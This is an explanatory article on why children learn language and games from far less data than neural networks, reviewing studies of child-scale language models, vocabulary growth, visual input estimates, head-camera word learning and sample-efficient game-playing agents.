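In one study, researchers trained small transformers on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of mostly spoken language. The three smaller sizes cover most estimates of how many words a child has heard by age five. For these sizes, the researchers also made a version of the training data without any sentences that directly demonstrated the correct rule. They then tested whether the models could pick the grammatical sentence in 4,500 pairs, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

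| | 10 million words, no direct examples | 100 million words | GPT-2, 40 GB of text | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% | one type: 55% at 3–4, 93% at 4–5 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 51.9% | 78.7% | 38% before about 4½, 80% after |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 73.1% | 77.5% | 58% at 4, 89% at 6 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 92.1% | 43.6% | – |

(The children's figures come from older experiments in which they acted out sentences or produced their own, so only the trends are comparable. The 100-million-word set kept the direct examples and contained much more written text.)

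With 10 million words and no direct examples, the models did better than chance on all four. This counts against the claim that learning anything about these rules from such input requires innate grammar. But 52.8% is barely better than guessing. Yang and colleagues also tested a model that only counts runs of up to five words. On the same text, it scored 60.7% on yes/no questions and 77.4% on "wanna", as good as the transformer or better, so the transformer's scores on those two tests needn't reflect any knowledge of sentence structure. The islands result and the later improvement on reflexives are more convincing, because the counting model scored only 58.3% on islands and stayed below 50% on reflexives at every size.

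Children then pull ahead. By age six they score about 90% on reflexives, while the models score about 75% even with 100 million words. The models' scores were still rising between 10 and 100 million words, although Yang and colleagues describe them as reaching a plateau. They flattened after that, with GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text (probably several billion words) adding only about four points. With 50 million words, the upper estimate for a five-year-old's experience, the models scored only 62% to 65%. On yes/no questions, they made no progress within the range of words a child hears.

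More data and scale do eventually solve the problem. GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every part of the test. (GPT-2's poor result on "wanna" is probably because the word hardly ever appears in written text.)

Yang and colleagues also tried giving models the kinds of head start that might explain children's success. They pretrained one model on nested brackets to bias it toward phrases nested inside phrases. They steered another's attention toward words that are close together in the sentence's grammatical structure. They focused a third's attention on nearby words at first and gradually widened it, much as a child's working memory grows. The last two changes helped on general grammar tests, but none of the three consistently helped on the four hard cases. The researchers tested them only with 10 million words and one set of training choices, so other versions might work better. For now, the experiment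 weakens the argument that innate grammar is *necessary* for learning anything about these rules, but it doesn't show what lets children learn them so quickly.

### Children speed up

Frank's August 2026 study suggests that the difference may come from how children's learning changes over time. He analysed vocabulary checklists for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child's parents had filled in the checklist at least three times, marking which words the child could say.

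Researchers often picture word learning as filling buckets. Every word has a bucket, each time the child hears the word a drop falls in, and the child knows the word when the bucket is full. Frank's model allows the drops to get bigger as the child gets older. He calls it an accelerating accumulator. The probability that child $i$ says word $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\theta_i - \delta_j)}{1+\exp(\theta_i - \delta_j)}$$

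where $\delta_j$ is the word's difficulty and $\theta_i$ is the child's ability, which grows with age $t$:

$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right) + \log H$$

Here $\xi_i$ is how efficiently the child learns to begin with, $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month. Putting the second equation into the first gives the odds that the child says the word:

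$$\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = H\,e^{\xi_i-\delta_j}\left(\frac{t}{a_0}\right)^{\kappa_i}$$

The exponent $\kappa$ (kappa) therefore controls how fast the odds grow with age. Recordings show that adults talk to children at a roughly constant rate over these years, so age also stands in for the number of words heard. If $\kappa$ is 1, doubling the experience doubles the odds, and all experience counts equally. If $\kappa$ is above 1, later experience counts for more.

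Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. The chance at 24 months is 13% if $\kappa = 1$ and 75% if $\kappa = 11.5$, the value for the largest English dataset.

Across the five datasets, $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. A model with $\kappa$ fixed at 1 fitted badly. To account for the spread of difficulty among the checklist words, it implied that children would learn some at 5 months and others at 21 years. The accelerating model also predicted the next checklist better in 92% of cases for Norwegian children with five earlier checklists.

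For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on up to 24 million words of transcribed conversation with children, roughly as much as a three-year-old has heard. Models don't start saying a word the way children do, so he measured how fast their predictions of each word improved during training. The resulting slopes are on the same scale as $\kappa$ and clustered around 1. Repeated passes through the same text might have distorted that result, so he also trained 180 separate models on different amounts of text, from half a million words upwards, and again found no acceleration. The method used for models still gave slopes of about 8 and 10 when he applied it to two of the English datasets from children.

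The models' overall progress was just as steady. On Frank's fitted curve, each doubling of the training data removed about a fifth of the loss that more data could still remove, whether the doubling began at half a million words or ten million. Children gained more from each doubling of their language input as they got older.

Frank gives two likely causes. Children's memory and processing speed improve over these years, so they learn more from each sentence. They also learn how to learn, using the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Networks get similar practice in meta-learning. Frank's GPT-2 models had no such practice, and they were too small and had too little data for in-context learning to emerge. His result therefore applies to standard training at this scale, and a different training method might produce acceleration.

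He cautions that the evidence can't establish what causes the acceleration, because it comes from fitting statistical models to observations, and nobody intervened to change how fast children learned. He also notes that the checklists depend on parents' reports and record what children say, so a child who simply becomes more talkative will appear to have learned more words.

Another reason to be cautious about reading $\kappa$ as growth in the size of the drops is that a steep curve can also come from a bucket that needs many equal drops. If a child learns a word after about 50 useful exposures that arrive at random times, the odds of knowing it will rise with a slope of about 11 around the halfway point, without any acceleration. The model with $\kappa$ fixed at 1 doesn't rule this out, because in that model the odds rise in proportion to experience.

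Frank has some separate evidence that children need fewer exposures to learn later words. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank combined the ages at which children learn words with how often those words occur in speech, and found that the number of exposures before learning fell steeply with age for nouns, verbs and other word classes. This makes it more likely that learning really does accelerate, although it compares different words at different ages. A better test would teach equally hard words to children of different ages and count the exposures they need.

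### Does the speech itself explain the gap?

Another possibility is that children get better data. Frank warned in 2023 that even the best learning method might fail without high-quality input, such as conversation about what is happening around the child. His later experiment gives one reason to doubt this explanation, because models trained on real speech with children didn't accelerate.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained separate models on the speech recorded by each of 20 English-speaking families, using transcripts from BabyView, a collection of videos from cameras worn by young children. The largest family supplied 725,000 tokens, and all 20 together supplied about 2.8 million. On Zorro, a test of minimal pairs with simple vocabulary, GPT-2 models trained on one family averaged 55.2%, while those trained on all 20 scored 67.1%. On a test of basic world knowledge, every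 model stayed at about 50%, which is chance. Home conversation may not contain enough information about the wider world, although models trained on artificial dialogues did improve on that test as their training data grew to 200 million words.

Models trained on some families' speech scored several points higher than models trained on about the same amount of speech from other families. Models did better when neighbouring words were more predictable from each other and when the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech varied more. These links are tentative, since Feng and colleagues checked 175 features against only 25 sets of training data.

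Even if the differences between families are real, they are small compared with the gap. The combined data was about twenty times the size of the average family's and raised the grammar score by 12 points. At that rate, a four-point advantage from better speech would be worth a little under three times as much data, while the gap is a factor of thousands at the very least.

A more controlled follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026), suggests that even this may be too generous for grammar. Feng and Frank trained each model on exactly 100,000 words from one of 16 children's homes. Every child's models predicted new speech from the same home better than speech from other homes, but about 95% of that advantage came from the 6% of tested words that hadn't appeared in the model's training text, including names and household expressions.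 On grammar, the differences between the children's models were small compared with the variation between random samples and training runs.

Mixing the speech of up to 18 children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, made models better at predicting a pooled sample of children's conversations but didn't clearly improve their grammar. A test with 250,000 words gave weak signs that variety might help with grammar, so Feng and Frank don't rule out a benefit.

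The kind of text seems to affect what a model learns more than how much it learns overall. In the same study, models trained on real home speech generally did better on grammar, while those trained on artificial dialogues written for a two-year-old often did better at judging which words have similar meanings. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found a similar split in French and English. Speech to children improved grammatical judgments in models trained on one language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning. Yang and colleagues' models also did better on three of four grammar problems when trained on child-like text instead of Wikipedia.

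Feng and Frank's results also show that neural networks learn slowly at first. Even after the researchers had tuned GPT-2's training, a simple model that counts runs of up to five words predicted real home speech better than GPT-2 until the training data reached somewhere between 400,000 and 800,000 words. At Frank's average rate, a child hears that much in about a month.

The evidence against better speech as the main explanation is still limited because researchers have recorded so little of the speech children hear. The English BabyView collection contains 4.67 million usable words, less than an average child hears in a year, and the experiments on single children used about a week's worth. Nobody has yet trained a model on everything one child heard up to age three. Transcripts also leave out what the child was looking at, holding or trying to do while people were talking.

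## What sight, sound and movement add

By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has spent most of that time looking at things, handling them and moving around. If that experience teaches children much of what a language model has to work out from text, children seem efficient only because the comparison leaves out most of their data.

A 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong explains how this could work. A child already divides the world into animals, objects and events, so when someone points at a striped horse and says "zebra", she only has to attach the word to something she can pick out. A model trained on text alone has to infer what a zebra is from the words that tend to appear near "zebra".

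### How much a child sees

The best-known estimate of the missing data comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, he multiplied the number of fibres in the two optic nerves by the data each one carries and by a four-year-old's waking hours:

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \text{ bytes/s} \times 16{,}000 \text{ h} \times 3{,}600 \text{ s/h} \approx 1{,}150 \text{ terabytes}$$

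He compared this with a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes, and concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data.

The LessWrong essay corrects three of these numbers, most importantly the 10 bytes (80 bits) a second. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed guinea-pig retinas short films of natural motion and recorded the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Repeating each film 60 to 100 times let them separate the part of each cell's signal that depended on the film from random variation. Each cell carried between 6 and 13 useful bits a second, depending on its type. Even without any noise, cells firing at the same average rates could have carried only about 20 to 40 bits a second.

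Other measurements agree fairly well. *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina* gives a median of 7.5 bits a second for awake mice, and the studies reviewed in *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* report values from about 2 to 21. All these measurements come from animal cells, so the human figure is an extrapolation, but 10 bits a second looks like a much safer estimate than 80.

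The second correction is for overlap. Both eyes see mostly the same scene, so the essay counts the second eye as adding 20% to the first instead of doubling it. (The 20% is the essayist's own judgement.) The third is that training sets have grown, to as many as 40 trillion tokens for open models. Here is what each correction does to LeCun's ratio for a four-year-old:

| Correction, added to those above it | Visual input by age 4 | Text | Ratio |
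|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeCun's 2024 figures) | 1,150 TB | 20 TB | 58 |
| 10 bits per fibre, not 10 bytes | 144 TB | 20 TB | 7.2 |
| Overlap between the eyes | 86 TB | 20 TB | 4.3 |
| 40 trillion tokens of text | 86 TB | 80 TB | 1.1 |
| Text counted by information, not storage | 86 TB | 20 TB | 4.3 |

The last row is there because text takes up more space than its information requires. A token occupies about 16 bits on disk, but a reader who knows the language can guess much of what comes next, so the essay's estimate is that a token carries only about 4 bits of information. The retinal figure already measures information, so it is fairer to compare it with the information in text than with the text's size on disk. The essay's own calculation is for age 12, where the ratio falls from about 170 on LeCun's assumptions to about 4 if text is measured by storage, or 15 if it is measured by information.

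LeCun's newer estimates, including the 100 terabytes mentioned earlier, are also lower. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) assumes 1 byte per second per fibre, which gives 110 terabytes for the child, compared with 90 terabytes of text.

Even 15 is probably too high. The essay shrinks the text by removing whatever a good reader could predict, but nobody has removed the predictable part of what a child sees, such as a kitchen that looks much as it did yesterday. The retinal figure also treats every cell as an independent channel, although Koch and colleagues say the cells' messages partly overlap.

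### Bits received and bits used

The ratio also depends on where in the visual system one measures the information. According to *The restless brain*, about 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, a million leave it, and 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. (Koch and colleagues' rate implies ten times the middle figure for a human eye.) A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds. Over that time, the rate at the retina would give her 12,500 times as much information as the text corpus contains, while the rate at the cortex would give her an eightieth of what the corpus contains.

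Using a rate measured at an even later stage of processing brings back something like the original gap. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who estimate that the information that affects the outcome of a task, such as typing or remembering, flows at about 10 bits a second. At that rate, 12 years of waking life would come to 2 billion bits, and the text corpus would be 80,000 times larger. This rate shouldn't be read as a limit on learning, because it applies to doing things, and people may learn from far more of what they see than they can act on at once.

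None of these numbers is the right one, because they measure how much data arrives rather than how much there is to learn from it. The optic nerve carries millions of bits a second whether a child is watching someone tie a shoelace or staring at the ceiling. The thousandth time she sees a ball drop, she receives as many bits as the first time but learns much less.

This explains why estimates of the sensory input in a childhood can differ so much. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far below what a frontier model trains on. A hundred billion tokens is about 260 per waking second, while the LessWrong essay's rate for the optic nerve alone is 3 million per second, converted at 4 bits a token. Patel doesn't explain his conversion, but he must be counting something much closer to a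 summary of the scene than to the raw signal.

LeCun's 2026 slides describe V-JEPA 2, a model trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. He credits this line of models with "some level of common sense". If children's advantage over machines came mostly from hours of looking, one would expect the model to have much more common sense than that. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model was trained on unconnected clips and couldn't touch anything in them.

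### People who cannot see or hear

The strongest objection to the sensory explanation is that people don't need most of the data. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who commented on the LessWrong essay, thinks that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory. Yet he says people born blind, and deafblind people, are "basically just as smart and competent" as anyone else, except at tasks that need a missing sense. Patel makes the same argument.

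On Byrnes's percentages, the 15-fold data advantage of a sighted 12-year-old over a language model would become a sevenfold disadvantage for a blind 12-year-old and a 13-fold disadvantage for a deafblind one. If blind and deafblind children still reach ordinary general intelligence, it can't be because they received more data than the model.

The percentages matter a lot here, but they are uncertain. Byrnes says he didn't check his and that people disagree about how to calculate them. The LessWrong essay guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body might together supply as much data as vision. A blind child would then have half of a sighted child's data, which is still more than the corpus. Neither figure comes from a measurement of all the senses.

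Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites any studies of how blind or deafblind people develop. Research testing the claim would have to account for the fact that most people who are called deafblind have some sight or hearing, or once did. Helen Keller, the most famous example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Research would also have to separate the level people reach as adults from how fast they reach it, because sample efficiency is about speed. If a child reached the same level later, or needed much more deliberate teaching, that would be evidence that the missing data would have been useful.

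Patel's claim about deaf people is weaker. He says that those who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than the 200 million tokens of language he allows for a hearing person, and that this is still enough. But signing is language, and a deaf child in a fluent signing family may receive about as much language as a hearing child does. To support his argument, Patel would have to show that deaf people who had little language of any kind do equally well.

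A defender of the sensory explanation can also reply that touch teaches much of what sight does. A blind child learns that objects have shapes, stay where she put them and fall when she lets go, possibly from far fewer bits. She also hears sighted people talk about what they see. These replies seem to me a reasonable account of how blind children manage, but a defender who relies on them can no longer argue from the number of bytes. If a small, well-chosen part of the data is enough, the 86 terabytes can't be what makes a four-year-old efficient. The defender can still argue that some experience of a physical world helps, and blind and deafblind children have plenty of that.

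### A network that sees what one child saw

Researchers can test part of this idea by training a network on what a child saw and heard. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained their model on 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, which covered about 1% of the time he was awake during that period.

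The model consists of two networks. One turns a frame into a list of numbers and the other does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance occurred together, and dissimilar otherwise. If $v_i$ is the list for frame $i$ and $u_i$ the list for its utterance, then for a batch of $N$ pairs the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i \cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i \cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

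where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how heavily close competitors count. The loss is low when each frame matches its own utterance better than it matches the others in the batch. A second term does the same thing starting from the utterances. Nothing tells the model which word in "you want to pour that in the bucket?" goes with which part of the picture. It can only pick this up from many such pairs.

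In the tests, the model was given one word and had to choose the matching picture out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. One test used frames from the child's videos and covered 22 things, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs". The other used pictures of 64 kinds of object on a white background.

| Model | 22 things, child's videos | 64 objects, white background |
|---|---|---|
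| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| Same, with a vision network left random | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Classifier trained on hand-labelled pictures | 81.6% | 90.7% |

The shuffled version shows that the model learned from words and sights occurring together. Tested on the child's own surroundings, the model came within about five points of CLIP, which had trained on over 10,000 times as many pairs. Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that today's models can generalize meaningfully from less input than they get.

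The comparison with CLIP needs care, because CLIP's 66.7% on the home videos probably reflects blurry frames and ambiguous labels more than an inability to recognize the objects. A frame labelled "floor" may show several other things just as clearly, and CLIP gets almost everything right on the clean pictures. The small gap between the two models on the home videos therefore understates the difference between them, which is very large on the clean pictures. The child-trained model had learned what objects such as balls and cribs look like in one house, and on the clean pictures it got more than half right for only 16 of the 64 objects. Psychologists test infants with pictures much like these, and infants start linking words to what they see at 6 to 9 months.

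The main model's vision network was first trained on the child's video without any words. If the essay's account of "zebra" is right, this should have helped, because the model could already tell things apart before it had to name them. It helped only slightly, since a version that learned to see and name together from scratch still scored 58.3%.

Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* with all three children in the same collection, using about 500 hours of video with 266,000 automatically transcribed utterances. They trained separate models for each child and tested them on 41 things that all three had around them. The best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%, so the first result wasn't limited to one family. However, some of the first child's test videos overlapped with the training videos.

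More data of the same kind helped only modestly. The model for the first child scored 56.9% on the old 22-item test with automatic transcripts of roughly the original videos, and 63.2% with all of his videos, about 3.5 times as much data as in the original study. Vong and Lake suggest that the new videos mostly repeated the same scenes, or that the remaining test items were too noisy for any model.

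Vong and Lake watched a number of the videos from the child whose models did worst. They suspect that the child's parents were often talking to each other about something out of view, so the recorded speech had little to do with what the camera showed.

These models are still far from matching a two-year-old, who understands about 300 words. The tests cover common nouns for visible things, and even there the models do badly on words like "hand" and "toy", whose examples look very different from one another. The models use still frames, which leave out the movement that distinguishes "push" from "pull". The original model averages the words in an utterance, so it can't use grammar. Vong and Lake tried a transformer that uses word order and found no consistent benefit, though a test of one word at a time couldn't show much. Neither study trained a matching model on text alone, so they can't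 show whether sight reduces the amount of *language* a learner needs.

### Choosing what to learn from

Caroline Rowland, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, thinks it is a mistake to focus on the amount of data. In *Constructing language* (2026, first published online in June 2025), she, Westermann and colleagues propose a constructivist account, in which children build up a language system over time from their experience. The paper's keywords include a language-ready brain, a multimodal environment, active learning and dynamic development.

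The institute's summary, *Brains over Bots* (2025), argues that a child gets coordinated signals from several senses at once, so she can use one to interpret another. She also seeks out experiences by crawling towards a new toy, putting it in her mouth, and pointing at things that interest her. The experiences available to her change as she grows, because crawling lets her reach more things and pointing can get an adult to talk about what she is looking at. Language models mostly learn from text that someone else selected, in an order that doesn't depend on what they have already understood.

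Pointing is one example of why this could matter, because it makes an adult likely to talk next about whatever the child is attending to. The third child's recordings lacked this match between speech and attention. Vong and colleagues estimate that one directly labelled picture was worth at least seven ordinary utterances to a network. If pointing turned every passing mention into a clear label, a child might need roughly a seventh of the examples. That reduction would be small next to a gap of thousands, unless the true figure is much higher than their lower bound or the benefits build on each other.

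Rowland and colleagues offer a framework for building theories, but it doesn't yet quantify how much each part contributes. An active child both gets richer data and chooses it, so observing children can't separate the two effects. One way to separate them is a yoked design, in which one learner chooses what to look at or ask about and a second receives exactly the same sequence without having chosen it. If the first learns more, the choosing itself helped.

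The head-camera models are in the position of the second learner. The child decided where to turn his head and what to pick up, and the network was trained on the recording. It benefits from choices that would help any learner, such as holding a toy close so that it fills the view. But the child was looking at what he didn't know yet, so the network can't benefit from choices suited to the gaps in its own knowledge. To measure how much it helps a network to make its own choices, researchers would need to let one network choose its clips or ask for names, replay the same material to an identical network, and count how many examples each needed to learn the same words.

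## Learning an unfamiliar video game

Video games are convenient for measuring sample efficiency because the computer can log every frame the player sees and every button they press. They also let the learner choose what to try next, which the networks trained on children's recordings couldn't do.

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games by reinforcement learning. It started each game with an untrained network and received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It reached a human level or better on 29 of the games. The comparison was with a professional player who had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had played each for 924 hours.

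Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, picked out one of DQN's weak games, Frostbite, as a challenge for the field. The player builds an igloo piece by piece by jumping on moving ice floes, and has to get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours, DQN's score was less than 10% of the professional's. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96%, but slowly. One of them was at 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two, when random play gets about 1.5%. Two of the authors also tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, both beat the professional's average within 20 minutes. (They reported single sessions, while the professional's figure is an average of 30, so this is more of an anecdote than a measurement.)

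A reviewer objected that the person and the network were solving different problems, because the person had years of related experience. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that machines should try to solve the person's version of the problem. Their reply doesn't establish how much of a person's learning speed comes from earlier experience.

### What people bring to a game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much players rely on prior knowledge by redrawing a game so that they could no longer use it. In the original, the player climbs ladders between platforms, fetches a key and takes it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players were not told the goal and got no reward before the end. A separate group of 120 people played each version, and the shortest route was always the same.

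| Version | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as fire for ladders | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
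| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped people, but two more general expectations helped them more: that anything that stands out is worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. Without any of the cues, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game.

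The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested an agent on a smaller game. The agent needed about 4 million key presses to solve it. Hiding the objects' meaning, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space made no significant difference to how long the agent took. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its convolutional network is designed to treat things that look alike in the same way.

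The experiment also suggests roughly how much of the gap these priors explain. On a small game with normal graphics, people needed about 3,000 key presses, so the agent needed about 1,300 times as many. On the full game, hiding all the visual cues slowed people down elevenfold. If it slowed them down as much on the small game, the agent would still need over 100 times as many key presses as people.

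Some of that remaining factor also comes from priors. Players of the hardest version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Many of them gave up before finishing, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

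Priors can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found rewards hidden in space that looked empty.

### An agent that starts with objects and goals

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave a program human-like assumptions. Their agent, EMPA, assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, that some of them move or pursue goals, that things happen when objects touch, and that certain conditions end the game. It has to work out the particular rules by playing:

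1. It uses Bayes' rule to weigh possible sets of rules against what it has seen, much as Xu and Tenenbaum's model weighs the possible meanings of a word.
2. It looks for kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch each other, and plans how to bring them together.
3. It uses the most probable rules as a simulator, tries out sequences of actions in it, and favours those that reach a goal or subgoal, or get closer to one.

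A game with ten kinds of object has more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible descriptions in the language EMPA uses, but identifying one takes only about 125 bits of information. The agent can therefore learn a lot from a few well-chosen collisions.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, using a measure that rewards both finishing and finishing fast:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

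EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the games. DDQN, a successor of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 to finish two.

EMPA's success is strong evidence that the right assumptions are *enough* for human-like speed on games of this kind. But its assumptions fit these games unusually well. EMPA describes its guesses in a simplified version of the language in which the games are written, so it only has to find the right description. It also receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, so it doesn't have to find the objects on a screen. And since EMPA isn't a neural network, its success doesn't show whether a network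 could acquire similar assumptions by training.

### Practising in a learned simulator

An agent without human-like assumptions can also learn from less real play if it builds a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of an action. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that the agent then needs real play only to build the simulator and can do its trial and error inside it.

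EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe, is one of the most sample-efficient agents of this type. It works as follows:

1. A network turns the current screen into a list of numbers, called a state.
2. A second network predicts the next state and the reward for any action the agent might take.
3. Two more networks suggest promising actions and estimate how much reward will follow from a state.
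4. Before each move, the agent samples some actions, imagines what each would lead to, drops the weaker ones, and looks further ahead along the rest.
5. It plays the best action in the real game and stores what happened.
6. Training makes the predictions match what happened, and makes the suggested actions match the ones that the search preferred.

The agent also learns repeatedly from its old games. The rewards it earned early on are a poor guide to how good a position is, because it was playing badly at the time. So it goes back to stored positions and searches again with its current networks. If an imagined line of play lasts $H$ steps, its value is

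$$\hat r_0 + \gamma \hat r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\hat r_{H-1} + \gamma^{H}\,\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, $\hat V(\hat s_H)$ is the estimated value of the state at the end, and $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent averages this over many imagined lines. Early in training and for recent games, it relies on the real rewards instead, because its simulator is still unreliable there.

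### Two hours of Atari

The standard test for such agents is Atari 100k, which allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games, or about 1.85 hours of play. Researchers report a human-normalized score:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Random play scores 0 and the human scores 1. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 for EfficientZero V2, and call this superhuman performance after two hours. (The scores they list for each game work out to 2.68 and 1.23, a difference that doesn't matter here.) A mean of 2.43 sounds as if the agent plays more than twice as well as a person, but the individual games look very different:

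| Game | Random | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

The agent beat the human on 15 games and lost on 11. Since a score can't fall far below 0 but can rise far above 1, a few big wins outweigh many bad losses. Five games contribute two-thirds of the total. If each game's score were capped at 1, the mean would be 0.66.

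Other agents show the same pattern. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 146% of the human score and a median of 37% for an agent called DIAMOND. The median is more representative, but it leaves out a lot. EfficientZero V2's median would be the same if the agent had scored zero on all 11 games where it scored below the human level. *AI GameStore* (2026), a test of AI models on 100 games, uses a geometric mean instead, so a score of ten times the human level on one game only offsets a score of one tenth of the human level on another.

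The human baseline is also weaker than it seems. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the professional's scores that DeepMind published in 2015. The professional had practiced for about two hours, so the scores are a reasonable standard for speed of learning but not for mastery. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that no agent had averaged 80% of the human world records, even with far more than two hours of play.

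Still, agents have improved greatly. After two hours of play on Frostbite, the DQN successor reached less than 3.5% of the professional's score. EfficientZero V2 reached 26%, and an agent called BBF reached 55%, although the test conditions weren't identical. BBF uses a larger network and trains on its stored games more often, but it doesn't plan with a world model, so a world model isn't the only way to learn more from two hours of play.

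The failures have been harder to fix. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on this test. On Alien, the human scored 7,128 and EfficientZero V2 scored 1,558. The best agent in a table in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scored 1,205.

Freeway shows one reason people need less practice than agents to learn a new game. A person can look at the screen and guess the goal. The player scores only after crossing the whole road, and *DyMoDreamer* points out that an untrained agent pressing buttons at random will almost never do that. EfficientZero V2 scored 0 on the game. A simulator can turn one successful crossing into thousands of practice crossings, but the agent has to succeed once before it can predict the reward.

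### Minecraft from recordings

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, went further and trained an agent, Dreamer 4, that never played the real game while learning. Its task was to get a diamond in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play in three phases:

1. **Learning the simulator.** One network compresses the video frames. Another learns to predict what comes next, given the earlier frames and actions, by restoring frames that the researchers have corrupted with noise.
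2. **Learning to imitate.** The researchers add parts that predict, for a given task, what the human player did and what reward followed. The agent can now copy people.
3. **Practising in imagination.** Starting from a recorded moment, the agent chooses actions and the simulator shows the results. Training makes an action more likely if things went better than expected and less likely if they went worse, while keeping the agent fairly close to human play.

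Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds this way, and it used a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent that had also learned from recordings. Its simulator learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video came with a record of which keys the player pressed. Learning from recordings would be useful for robots and cars, where mistakes during practice are expensive.

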